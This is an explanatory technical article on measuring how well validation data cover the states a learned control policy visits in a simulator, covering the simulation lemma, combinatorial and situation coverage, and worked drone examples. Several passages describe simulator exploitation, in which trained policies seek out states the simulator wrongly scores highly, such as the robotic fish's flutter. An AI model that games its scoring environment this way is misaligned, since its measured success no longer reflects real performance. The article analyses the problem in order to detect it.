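# Measuring how well validation data covers the states a trained policy visits

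## Why can a validated simulator still be wrong where the policy goes?

In control engineering, a simulator is a computer program that predicts what a physical system will do next from its current state and its controller's action. Engineers train and test controllers for aircraft, vehicles and robots in simulators because simulated crashes do no damage and simulations can run much faster than real time. Many of these controllers are now learned. A reinforcement learning algorithm tries actions in the simulator, receives a score for each run, and repeatedly adjusts the controller to score higher. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to an action.

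Before a military organisation relies on a simulator, it normally carries out verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the program computes what its designers intended. Validation compares its predictions with measurements from the real system, called validation data. Accreditation is the official decision that the simulator may be used for a specified purpose. A simulator can pass all three and still be badly wrong in some states, because validation often ends in a score averaged over the measured states, and a trained policy may spend most of its time in others. Coverage is how well the validation data represent the states the policy visits. It depends on both the data and the policy, so the same flight logs can cover one policy well and another badly.

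A state-action point is a state of the system and its surroundings, together with the action taken in that state. For example, a drone might be flying at 30 metres per second into a light headwind while its controller pitches the nose up. A policy's occupancy is the share of its time that it spends at each point, averaged over an episode (one run from start to finish). Because gusts vary, the same point can lead to different next states, so each point has a real distribution of next states and a simulated one. The one-step error at a point is the distance between those two distributions.

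Theorists usually measure this with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same state. If the real drone stalls within the next step 30% of the time and the simulated drone does so 10% of the time, the distance is at least 0.2.

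### Where validation data come from

Real measurements are scarce. *Physical AI* (2026) lists the limits as time on the robot, operators, and the work of resetting the environment after each run. So engineers rely mostly on logs of earlier flights by human pilots or an older controller, plus scripted tests such as a sweep of control inputs across a planned range. Pilots avoid the edges of the flight envelope, and test planners script the conditions they already expect to matter.

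The problem is worse because the policy is trained in the simulator, so whoever collects the simulator's data cannot know which states the policy will visit. Holding back part of the data for validation doesn't solve this, because the held-back part comes from the same flights and contains the same kinds of points as the rest. It is still good practice, since, as *Physical AI* points out, trajectories used to fit a simulator cannot show that the fit is accurate.

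Validation data can be narrow. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines 200 seconds of simulated walking that the developers of a neural-network simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, had released. The robot trots throughout, under about twenty speed commands, and never falls. A thigh touches the ground in one row out of 10,000. A held-out episode of this recording therefore tests a simulator only on other speeds of the same trot.

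### What training does with the simulator's errors

Gaps in the data matter more often for a trained policy than for one that wanders at random, because training steers the policy towards states that score well in the simulator. Where data are thin, the simulator can make a region look worse than it is, in which case training steers the policy away and the error does little harm beyond a missed opportunity. The simulator can also make the region look better than it is, and training then steers the policy in. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) describes how a model fitted on data that rarely reach a region may make that region look much better than it is, which draws the learned policy towards it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) calls the result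 simulator exploitation.

*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example with a robotic fish. The team trained swimming policies in a simulator where thrust depends only on how fast the tail is moving at that instant. Tail speed is proportional to stroke width times frequency, so a stroke a tenth as wide at ten times the frequency produces the same simulated thrust. A real fish propels itself partly by shedding vortices, which the simulator leaves out. The team had fitted the water model on scripted runs with tail beats between 1 and 4 Hz, which had 92% of their tail-velocity power below 4 Hz. A policy free to command the motor directly settled on a fast, tiny flutter with only 44% of its tail-velocity power below 4 Hz. Capping the motor's speed did not help, because the policy then lowered the amplitude and raised the frequency further.

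Maloney and colleagues never ran the fluttering policy on the real fish, so nobody knows whether it would have failed, and they had no measurement to judge it by. The policy they did deploy could choose only the parameters of a smooth rhythmic stroke with a frequency ceiling. It came within 20 cm of its target in 13 of 22 undisturbed trials and 7 of 8 disturbed ones. Even this policy went somewhat outside the validated range. On hardware, they measured 62% of its velocity power below 4 Hz, which they treat as a lower bound, and part of the shortfall came from a ceiling set at 6 Hz by mistake. The policy still swam, so a visit outside the validated range shows a lack of evidence rather than a failure.

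Singh rebuilt the simulator for ANYmal, a walking robot, from its published description and trained new copies on the released recording. The copies predicted held-out walking well, but policies trained inside them fell in all 80 test episodes in a separate physics model that stood in for the robot. Inside the learned simulators, whose training data contained no falls, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. The failed policies' states and commands in simulation were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' own walking policy.

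Better prediction scores did not fix this either. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the developers' released simulator on data from the physics model, and all 18 predicted held-out walking better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of them produced policies that could not walk, including the three with the lowest one-step error.

Coverage may not explain all of this result. Singh also trained simulators from scratch on 6 million steps of broader data, including random motion and attempts by failed policies, and those simulators did not produce walking policies. Singh attributes part of that failure to design mistakes in the training. Coverage is probably a large part of the explanation, but the experiment does not show how large.

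Dann and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on four standard control tasks. They fitted one simulator for average accuracy on data gathered by an ordinary learning policy, and another on data gathered deliberately where the simulator's error was large. Policies trained only in the first simulator failed to achieve meaningful scores in three of the four tasks. Policies trained with the second came close to the best achievable score in all four. Here too, a physics benchmark stood in for the real world. Exploitation of simulator errors is therefore well documented when a policy moves from one simulator to another, but less so on hardware, at least in these studies.

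### The simulation lemma

How much can one-step errors distort the score of a whole episode? The basic answer is the simulation lemma. Take an episode of H steps whose score lies between 0 and some maximum R, and write e₁ for the expected one-step error (in total variation distance) at the first step, e₂ at the second, and so on. Then:

|expected real score − expected simulated score| ≤ R × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H)

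Because occupancy is an average over the episode, the sum in brackets equals H times the mean one-step error over the policy's occupancy. The error at each point is therefore weighted by how often the policy visits it, and errors at points it never visits contribute nothing.

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, under a stronger assumption. If the model has every transition probability right to within a small margin, for every state and action, then any policy earns nearly the same score in the model as in reality. They needed this for a learning algorithm that counts a state as known only after trying each action there often enough, and lumps all other states into a single dead end with no payoff. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a low worst-case error over all state-action pairs is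 hard to achieve or even assess in practice. A later form of the lemma weights the error by the policy's own visits. Ahmed and Khalil (2026) prove this form in *Memphis* for a language model that simulates two human workers and the city around them, without requiring that the current state capture everything relevant about the past.

The proof compares two drones, one real and one simulated, that start in the same state under the same policy. The policy receives the same observations from both, so it chooses the same action for both; if it randomises, the drones share one random draw. We then draw their next states jointly so that they match as often as the two distributions allow. If the total variation distance between the distributions is e, the next states differ with probability exactly e. This joint draw, called a coupling, leaves each drone's own probabilities unchanged, so neither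 expected score changes.

The two drones continue in this way while they agree, and run independently once they part. Their scores in an episode can differ only if they part, and then by at most R, so the expected scores in the two worlds differ by at most R times the probability that the drones part at some point. To part at a given step, they must still be together when it begins, and the draw at that step must separate them. The probability of this is at most the expected one-step error at that step, and summing over the steps gives the lemma.

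### Real visits or simulated visits?

The expectation in the lemma can be taken over either the real drone's visits or the simulated drone's. Both work because the proof counts an error only while the two drones are still together, when they visit the same point. Dropping that condition gives the final formula, which averages over all the visits of whichever drone was chosen. *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) takes the expectation over real visits, and *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) takes it over simulated ones.

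Before the first flight, the simulator's logs are the only record of where the policy goes, and the lemma lets an evaluator use them instead of guessing the real drone's path. Suppose the simulated drone recovers from a stall that would continue in reality. The real drone ends up in a spin that appears nowhere in the simulated log, but the bound still includes the mistake at the last point the two drones shared, where the simulator gave the wrong odds of recovery. Singh's simulators had this kind of error. Given the true history of a robot about to fall, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in 0 to 12% of cases.

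Simulated visits do not supply the errors themselves, though. The one-step error at a simulated point is still a comparison with the real system, and somebody has to have measured the real system there. If nobody has, that term of the sum is unknown, and more simulation will not reveal it. (There is one mild exception. If engineers can establish that the real drone could never reach a certain simulated point under this policy, they may leave its error out, because the drones must already have parted before reaching it.)

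The simulated log also doesn't reliably show where the real drone will fly. By the same coupling argument, the real and simulated distributions of states can differ by as much as the accumulated one-step errors. The log is a decent guide to real visits if those errors are small, but it may not be if they are large or unknown, and the purpose of the exercise was to find out which is the case. Coverage of the simulated visits can therefore support a bound on the score without showing that the data cover the real flight.

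*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) restates an exact version of the lemma from Yu and colleagues (2020). In this version, the score gap equals a sum over simulated visits. Each visit contributes the difference between the expected future score from the simulator's next state and that from the real next state. Errors that swap one harmless state for another contribute nothing, and errors in opposite directions cancel. However, the future scores are those the policy would earn in the real system, which are unknown before deployment. The proof in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* leads to the reverse version, which takes the future scores from the simulator and the visits from the real system. Both versions therefore need information from the real system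 that is missing before deployment. The lemma deals with this by assuming the worst about the future score, so it gives an upper bound on the gap.

### A drone in five bands

In an invented example, a policy flies a fixed-wing drone. For simplicity, the example describes each state-action point by one variable, the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It divides the angles into five bands, from A (lowest) to E (highest). Engineers have 200 validation samples from earlier flights, none of them in band E. The policy's occupancy of each band comes from the simulator's logs. The example assumes that, within each band, the simulator's mean error is the same for the validation samples as for the policy's visits.

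| Band | Validation samples | Share of validation data | Policy occupancy | Mean one-step error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| B | 60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| C | 30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| D | 10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| E | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | unknown |

A validation report might include the average one-step error over the validation data, which is 0.50 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0235.

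Weighted by the policy's visits, bands A to D contribute 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.050 to the average error. Band E's error could be anything from 0 to 1, and its weight is 0.10, so it adds between 0 and 0.10. The policy's average error is therefore between 0.050 and 0.150, about two to six times the reported figure.

Suppose an episode lasts five steps and is scored from 0 to 1. Putting the validation average into the lemma gives 5 × 0.0235, or about 0.12. This does not bound the score gap, because it averages over the validation points instead of the policy's visits. Using the policy's visits gives a bound between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the simulator's error in band E. If the policy scores 0.9 in simulation, the first calculation would suggest a real score of at least 0.78. The bound guarantees only 0.65 if the simulator is perfect in band E, and 0.15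 if it is completely wrong there.

The rise from 0.0235 to 0.050 comes from weighting the existing data for bands A to D by how often the policy visits each band, which is the idea behind importance weighting. However, 0.030 of the 0.050 comes from band D, which has only ten samples. The rest of the range, from 0.050 to 0.150, comes from the uncovered share, the fraction of the policy's occupancy where there are no validation data. That share is 0.10, and reweighting the 200 samples cannot reduce it.

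Ahmed and Khalil make a similar distinction in their own simulator. They separate estimation error, which occurs in observed situations and shrinks as observations accumulate, from coverage error, which occurs in situations nobody has observed and can be reduced only by observing them. Their third source of error is bias, the simulator's departures from the facts its builders gave it. None of their checks measured coverage error. They also did not estimate one-step errors, so their bound has no numerical value.

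The values from 0.25 to 0.75 are upper limits on the gap, not forecasts of it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the usual bound becomes very loose when errors are large or episodes are long, because the probability it counts as lost can add up to more than 1. If the one-step error were 0.15 at every point, the drones would still be together after five steps with probability at least 0.85⁵, or about 0.44. The gap could then be at most 0.56, compared with the 0.75 obtained by adding the five errors. But this tighter bound requires a limit on the error at every point, and band E has no limit below 1.

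The plain bound is uninformative for long episodes. Even at an average error of 0.0235, the sum passes 1 after 43 steps, which is less than one second of operation at the ANYmal robot's 50 control steps a second. The lemma is useful mainly for showing which errors count and how heavily, and much less for certifying a real mission.

The example also assumes that engineers can measure the distance between the simulator's next-state distribution and the real one, which is hard because they observe only one next state at a time. Ross and Bagnell point out that this distance (they use twice the total variation) cannot be computed from such samples. They offer substitutes that bound it from above and can be minimised on data, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which amounts to fitting the simulator by maximum likelihood. Total variation can also be too strict in continuous spaces. If the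 drone and the simulator are both deterministic, a prediction that is one millimetre off has a one-step error of 1, the same as a prediction that is a kilometre off. Dann and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance there because it grows with how far off the prediction is, but using it requires assuming that the expected score changes smoothly with the state.

### The match between data and policy

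Ross and Bagnell considered an engineer who collects data once, fits a model, and computes a policy that does well in the model. They bounded how much worse that policy can be, in reality, than some comparison policy. Apart from any shortfall in the optimisation, the bound is the model's average error on the data, times a constant for the length of the task, times the mean of two mismatch factors, one for each policy. Each factor, known as a coverage constant, is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a point and how often that point appears in the data. The bound is tight, in that they can construct cases where it holds exactly.

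They regard the first factor as unavoidable, since nobody can expect to compete with a policy that mostly visits states the data hardly cover. They call the second the major drawback of collecting data only once, because the engineer cannot know the learned policy in advance. This second factor can be arbitrarily large if the data come from an older policy and the new one visits states the older one never did. The survey of model-based reinforcement learning gives a related bound that splits the score gap into the model's error on the data and the divergence between the evaluated policy and the policy that collected the data.

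Their remedy is to repeatedly run the current policy on the real system, add the resulting data to the dataset, refit the model and compute a new policy. Half of each new batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration scheme. The guarantee then no longer includes the learned policy's mismatch factor. They tried this on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. In the hovering task, collecting data once gave good control with only one of three data sources, while collecting it repeatedly did so with all three.

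For a military drone, this remedy means repeatedly flying early versions of the policy on the real aircraft before anyone has grounds to trust them. Where that is too dangerous or too expensive, engineers have only the existing validation data and a simulated record of where the policy goes, and they have to work out how well the data covers the states in that record.

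## How is coverage of situations counted?

The simplest way to compare validation data with a policy's log is to sort both into the same grid and look for cells that contain states from the log but none from the validation data. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, proposed counting the filled cells when testing autonomous robots. A tester chooses variables that describe the robot's circumstances, such as weather and terrain, divides each into a few classes, and counts how many combinations of classes occurred in the tests. Each combination is a situation and corresponds to one cell.

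One worked example is a self-driving car at road junctions. If roads can leave a junction only to the north, south, east and west, a junction can have 15 shapes, from a dead end to a crossroads. The car may meet four kinds of road user: cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. Covering each shape once and each road user once gives 19 items to test. Covering every combination of shape and road user gives 60, which takes longer but has a better chance of catching a fault that appears only when, say, a lorry swings wide on a particular turn.

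The count assumes that the robot behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, throughout a cell. Alexander and colleagues call this a uniformity hypothesis and admit that it can be false. The grid ignores which way the lorry is turning and when it arrives, so a tester could cover all 60 cells without running the dangerous case. Alexander and colleagues think a coverage metric has little value unless there is some reason to believe that its cells divide the world sensibly, such as past experience of which combinations caused trouble.

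Validating a simulator requires a different uniformity hypothesis, that the simulator's error is about the same throughout a cell. The drone example above assumed this for its five bands. The robotic fish shows how a poor choice of variables can break the assumption. A grid based only on tail speed, the one input to the simulated thrust, could have put the policy's tiny flutter in the same cell as the ordinary strokes of the validation runs. Adding tail-beat frequency as a second variable puts the flutter in an empty cell. Engineers who take their variables only from the simulator's inputs therefore risk leaving out of the grid the same factors that the simulator omits. Alexander and colleagues describe a similar problem with robot software that distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Tests based on those three classes may never reveal that the software doesn't account for snow.

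They also separate the situations a tester sets up before a run from those the robot enters during it, and generally prefer to count the situations the robot enters. The same preference makes sense for validation data, because a test card may specify 25 metres per second in gusty wind, but only the flight log shows whether the aircraft flew that way.

### Pairs and triples

Grids grow quickly. Ten variables with five classes each make almost 9.8 million cells, and 200 validation samples can fill at most 200 of them. Software testers ran into this problem long ago and responded by counting small combinations of values instead of whole cells. Combinatorial coverage at strength t is the share of all possible combinations of t values, each from a different variable, that appear at least once in the data:

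CCₜ = (t-way combinations present in the data) / (t-way combinations possible)

Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) illustrate pairwise coverage with four on/off inputs in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST. Four inputs form six pairs, and each pair can be set in four ways, so 24 value pairs are possible. Their small test set contains 19 of them, so its pairwise coverage is 79%.

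Counting pairs makes sense for software because studies have traced most failures to one or two inputs, and progressively fewer to three or more. But test suites written by experienced engineers often miss combinations. Kuhn and colleagues report that nearly 7,500 tests for a NASA spacecraft left out some pairs. Manual tests at Bombardier Transportation, a train manufacturer, covered on average 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of six-way combinations.

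But a physics simulator's errors may not follow the same pattern as software bugs. Suppose a drone's situation has three variables with two classes each: speed (slow or fast), wind (calm or gusty) and payload (light or heavy). Each of the eight combinations is a cell. Engineers have made four validation flights, and the policy's simulated log shows how often it visits each cell.

| Speed | Wind | Payload | Validation flights | Policy occupancy |
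|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | calm | light | 1 | 0.25 |
| slow | calm | heavy | 0 | 0 |
| slow | gusty | light | 0 | 0 |
| slow | gusty | heavy | 1 | 0 |
| fast | calm | light | 0 | 0 |
| fast | calm | heavy | 1 | 0.35 |
| fast | gusty | light | 1 | 0 |
| fast | gusty | heavy | 0 | 0.40 |

All 12 possible pairs of values appear in the four flights, so pairwise coverage is 100%. Fast flight with a heavy payload appears in the second row, fast flight in gusts in the third, and gusts with a heavy payload in the fourth. Yet none of the flights combined all three conditions, and the policy does so 40% of the time. If the wing bends badly only when all three coincide, the simulator could match every validation flight and still be wrong for 40% of the policy's operation. Measuring coverage of triples, which is only 50%, would have revealed the gap.

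### Comparing two data sets

Another drawback of combinatorial coverage here is that it measures the data against everything that could conceivably happen. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) recounts that early attempts to apply it to neural networks were criticized because most of the possible combinations never occur naturally. Similarly, some cells in a drone's grid may be physically impossible, and the policy may never go near many of the others.

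Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, defined a metric that compares one data set with another instead. They developed it for machine-learning data, where the question is whether the training examples represent those a model will meet in use. For a policy's log and a set of validation data, the set-difference coverage at strength t is:

SDCCₜ = (t-way combinations in the policy's log but not in the validation data) / (t-way combinations in the policy's log)

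The measure's name is slightly confusing, because a high value means poor coverage. The value is 0 if every combination in the policy's log also occurs in the validation data, and 1 if none does. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft, where a ground speed of 5 metres per second, no obstruction within 10 metres, and a position in region A make one three-way combination. Continuous readings such as speed have to be grouped into ranges before combinations can be counted.

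In the eight-cell table, the pairwise set difference is 0, because the validation flights contain every possible pair. The three-way set difference is 1/3, because the policy visits three cells and one of them has no validation flight.

The order of the two data sets matters. vtnsi's *CODEX*, a Python package that computes both metrics (vtnsi is the GitHub account of Virginia Tech's National Security Institute), comes with an example of two small tables of animals. The second table contains 11 pairs of values, 2 of which are missing from the first, a difference of 18%. The first contains 10 pairs, 1 of which is missing from the second, so in that direction the difference is 10%. For validation, the useful direction starts from the policy's log. Validation data from places the policy never visits do no harm, and anyone who divides by the contents of the validation data by mistake will get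 an answer to a different question. (Whether a large set difference goes with large simulator error is a separate matter, which only experiments can settle.)

CODEX also lists the missing combinations. The list is probably more useful to a test planner than the percentage, because each combination describes a flight that someone could make. Defence testers have taken some interest in the approach. Staff from the Pentagon's operational test office attended the opening workshop of NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* in September 2024. The project, run jointly with Virginia Tech, includes exercises with CODEX.

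### Cells, visited cells and occupancy

Coverage in the eight-cell table can be 50%, 67% or 60%, depending on what you count. The validation flights fill 4 of the 8 cells, so they cover 50% of all cells. They fill 2 of the 3 cells that the policy visits, so they cover 67% of visited cells. The policy spends 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60 of its time in those 2 cells, so the flights cover 60% of occupancy.

These three figures can change independently. If the policy spent only 2% of its time flying fast in gusts with a heavy payload, and the rest in the other two cells it visits, the share of occupancy covered would rise to 98%. The other two figures would stay at 50% and 67%.

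The share of all cells is the only measure available before a policy exists, so it suits test planning. For instance, *SCALOFT* (2025) tests a simulated drone in a mine on a 32-cell grid of five two-valued variables, and computes coverage as the number of generated test cases divided by the number possible. The share of visited cells equals 1 minus the set difference when t equals the number of variables. This share ignores cells the policy never visits, but it counts a cell the policy crosses once in a thousand episodes the same as one where it spends most of its time.

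For bounding the score gap, the right measure of coverage is the share of the policy's occupancy that the validation data covers, because the simulation lemma weights each error by how often the policy meets it. The uncovered share has to be very small to be harmless. Over an episode of 50 steps, an uncovered share of 2% can add 50 × 0.02 = 1 to the lemma's bound, which is the whole range of a score between 0 and 1.

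Occupancy is usually measured from rollouts (simulated episodes run with the policy), but it can also be calculated from a model of how situations follow one another. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) defines 16 situations using four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is present, and assigns estimated probabilities to the moves between them. These probabilities imply how much time the vehicle spends in each situation, but the result is only as reliable as the estimates. Situations can also be weighted by risk. *Targeting the Right Situations* (2026) ranks situations for mining drones by risk so that testers deal with the most critical ones first. This is a sensible way to order tests, but a risk-weighted percentage does not measure how much of the policy's time the data represent.

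In the five-band drone example, the policy visits every band, so the first two shares are equal. Four of the five bands contain validation data, which makes 80% of cells, and the policy spends 90% of its time in those four. These figures count a band as covered if it has at least one sample. If engineers require 20 samples instead, with the same data and policy, band D no longer counts because it has only 10. Three of the five bands remain, and the policy spends 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 of its time in them, so both figures fall to 60%.

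One way to choose how many samples a cell needs is to calculate how high the rate of unacceptable predictions could plausibly be even if every sample turned out acceptable. If engineers score each prediction as acceptable or not, and all n independent samples in a cell are acceptable, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With one sample the limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. It falls to 26% with 10 samples, 14% with 20 and 3% with 100. This calculation requires independent samples, and 20 consecutive rows of a log recorded 50 times a second cover only 0.4 seconds of a single manoeuvre. It is therefore safer to count separate flights, or at least separate manoeuvres.

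### How fine should the cells be?

Measured coverage depends on how finely the grid divides the states, ranging from 100% with a single cell to almost none with a fine enough grid. Suppose engineers split band D of the drone example by airspeed. The policy spends 0.10 of its time in slow flight in this band and 0.20 in fast flight, but all ten of the band's samples came from slow flight. If one sample is required per cell, the share of occupancy covered falls from 90% to 70%, even though the drone and the data are unchanged.

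Dividing cells more finely can never raise the share of occupancy covered, because every small cell with enough samples lies inside a larger one that already had enough. It can raise or lower the share of cells filled. If engineers split band A, with its 100 samples, into five narrower bands that each keep some data, 8 of the 9 resulting cells are filled and the share of cells filled rises from 80% to 89%, while the share of occupancy covered stays at 90%. A contractor could therefore raise the share of cells filled by subdividing cells it had already sampled well.

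Choosing a cell width means trading off the two mistakes. In wide cells, the simulator's error may vary a great deal, so that samples from slow flight count as coverage of fast flight. In narrow cells, the error is more plausibly uniform, but most cells will be empty, even where the error hardly changes from one cell to the next. Each cell is counted separately from its neighbours, so a state in an empty cell counts as uncovered even if a hundred samples lie just across the boundary. A state in a wide cell counts as covered even if the cell's only sample is at the far end.

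Engineers should at least report the grid and sample threshold with any coverage percentage. It would also help to fix both before looking at the policy's log, and to repeat the count on a coarser and a finer grid. If the uncovered share jumps from 10% to 30% after one reasonable split, the 10% figure was unreliable.

### Cells the rollouts have not reached yet

The policy's occupancy is an estimate from a limited number of rollouts. A policy that enters a spin once in a thousand episodes may never do so in the 500 that the engineers ran, and the cell for spins will then be missing from its log.

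A formula from the statistics of rare species gives an idea of how much is missing. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If n independent draws from the policy's occupancy include N₁ cells that appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next draw falls in a cell not seen before is:

N₁ / n

This works because a draw's cell is missing from the other n − 1 draws exactly when that cell appears only once in the whole sample. This is true of a fraction N₁/n of the draws. That fraction is an unbiased estimate of the chance that, after n − 1 draws, the next one lands in a new cell, and the chance after n draws is nearly the same. So if 500 draws include 6 cells seen only once, the policy probably spends about 1.2% of its time in cells missing from the sample.

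The draws have to be independent, and consecutive steps of a rollout are not. If 3 of the 500 rollouts each enter a cell that no other rollout enters and stay there for 40 steps, counting every step gives each of those cells 40 visits. No cell then has exactly one visit, and the estimate is zero. One remedy is to draw a single random step from each rollout, but this discards most of the logged steps. Another is to treat whole rollouts as the draws. Since 3 of the 500 entered a cell that no other rollout did, the next rollout has an estimated 0.6% chance of entering at least one new cell. This is a chance per episode rather than the share of time the policy spends in new cells.

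Even when the estimate is zero, the policy may still visit unseen cells. A cell with a probability of 0.1% has about a 61% chance of going unseen in 500 independent draws. The estimate also applies only to cells that the policy would reach in the simulator, under the same starting conditions and spread of weather. If the real drone spins and the simulated one never does, more simulated rollouts will not reveal the problem. Engineers can treat the missing time as uncovered, which is cautious because some of the unseen cells may contain validation data.

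### Does filling more cells find more faults?

Researchers at the University of York have run three experiments to test situation coverage as a way of finding faults in driving software. In each, they planted faults in a simulated car's controller, then compared tests chosen to fill new cells with tests chosen at random.

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, used a simple road network in which the car had to reach a target without hitting anything. They divided situations into a grid of 216 cells using three distances, such as the distance from the target to the nearest obstacle, with six levels each. The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 candidate maps and ran only those that would fill an empty cell. The random method ran every map it generated, with the same computing time. They ran each map with seven planted faults, one at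 a time, and repeated the experiment five times.

Coverage guidance filled about 80% of the cells and random generation about 36%. Both methods found all seven faults. Each map revealed an average of 5.05 faults under coverage guidance and 4.50 under random generation, which the researchers did not consider a practical difference. When they varied the effort so that coverage ranged from 38% to 68%, coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how many runs found a fault. The faults may have been too easy to trigger to show a difference between the methods, since the researchers had picked 7 out of 20 for being easy to trigger. The car also had accidents in about a third of runs with no planted fault, and some of these would have been mistaken for discoveries of planted faults.

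In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) moved to CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, and sent two cars into conflict at a T-junction. They had 12 combinations of routes and eight weather and road variables with six classes each. A full grid has about 20 million cells, so 100 runs could fill at most one in 200,000. They therefore balanced each variable separately, favoring classes that earlier runs had used less.

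Without planted faults, both methods produced 30 crashes in 100 runs. Tahir and Alexander attributed any crashes beyond that number to the planted fault. For their three faults, coverage guidance produced 28, 21 and 7 extra crashes, and random generation produced 39, 24 and 10. With 100 runs per setting, these differences could be due to chance, but they don't support coverage guidance. Tahir and Alexander argue that coverage guidance makes the crash rate for each of the 12 route combinations more trustworthy because it spreads runs evenly over them, whereas random generation may try some only once or twice.

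Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that the faults in the CARLA experiment had been too crude, and repeated it with subtler ones. Without a fault, the car braked for another vehicle if its detector was at least 70% confident. The earlier fault had raised this threshold to 95%, and the new one raised it to only 80%. They expected coverage guidance to do better with subtler faults, but random generation again did slightly better overall. With one of the new faults, the coverage-guided tests produced 27 crashes, fewer than with no fault, which suggests that random variation was hiding the fault's effect.

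All three experiments looked for faults in a controller, and none compared a simulator with a real car, so they don't show whether a simulator is more accurate in filled cells than in empty ones. They do give some reason to doubt that a grid of convenient variables groups situations usefully. If three distances to a target had captured what made the first car fail, filling more of the grid should have helped more clearly to find faults.

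### A count from the Memphis simulator

Ahmed and Khalil applied a count of this kind to Memphis, their simulation of a real job in Cairo. In the real trial, the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol directed two human workers over chat for five shifts. It was told to build as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it built two. The model and the workers dealt with 23 businesses, and the simulator's file of facts records what the workers saw there. Ahmed and Khalil drew values from plausible ranges for things nobody had observed, such as the stock of other shops.

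They then ran ten simulated trials, five of them with a one-page hint on where to buy parts and who could wire them. They sorted the 2,380 time-stamped entries in the simulator's logs by the businesses each one mentioned. Of the entries that named a business, 75.1% with the hint and 67.3% without it named only businesses from the real trial. If each business is treated as a cell and the number of log entries as a measure of time, these percentages are the shares of occupancy covered, leaving about a quarter uncovered with the hint and a third without it.

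Ahmed and Khalil say both percentages are too high. Both percentages count mentions instead of decisions, so an entry can count as covered regardless of what the agent's choice depended on. Also, 59 of the values recorded for the 23 known businesses were drawn from ranges, including how many lamps a technician could wire in a day. As with other wide cells, a visit to a shop counts as covering the whole shop, including facts about it that nobody checked. The percentages also leave out every entry that names no business.

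Coverage also changed with the agent. When a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, did the job in the same simulator, businesses outside the real trial appeared in its logs more often, especially without the hint, so the same real-world data represented its trials less well.

The count also shows roughly which steps contribute estimation error to Ahmed and Khalil's bound and which contribute coverage error. Bias applies to every step. Estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations. Technicians in the real trial missed a promised time in 3 of 5 cases, which puts the true rate between 27% and 85% with 90% probability. Narrowing that to within 10 percentage points either way would take about 65 cases, or 13 real trials of the same size. More real trials don't reduce bias, but an audit can catch it by checking the simulator's behaviour against the facts file.

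Observed situations can also contain mistakes. The simulated technicians who wired the lamps kept all 20 promised times because the facts file recorded lateness for only one technician, on the other side of the city. Audits against the file could not catch this, since the simulator was following it correctly. Ahmed and Khalil noticed the mistake only when they compared the simulated rate of missed promises with the real one.

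## How is distance from the validation data measured?

Measuring the distance from a state to the nearest validation samples avoids the sharp cell boundaries of a grid. Engineers who validate physics simulations have measured such distances for years, mostly to choose where to run the next expensive experiment. They first define an operating domain, the range of conditions in which they want to use the simulator, such as every combination of temperature and loading rate between stated limits. Each validation experiment is a point in that domain.

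Much of this work comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory and Clemson University. Hemez, Atamturktur and Unal (2010) argued in *Demonstrating the Improvement of Predictive Maturity of a Computational Model* that very few validation studies looked beyond goodness of fit, or how closely predictions match measurements. They added a number for coverage because a good fit is weak evidence that predictions are accurate under conditions far from those measured.

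### Metrics for validation experiments

In 2009 Atamturktur and others proposed using the mean distance to the nearest experiment. Egeberg (2014), in *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for Calibration and Validation*, describes the steps. Engineers rescale every variable so that the domain runs from 0 to 1, and stretch the variables that affect the simulator's output most. They spread g grid points evenly over the domain and find the distance dᵢ from each grid point to its nearest experiment. Then:

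mean distance = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_g) / g

A lower value means better coverage.

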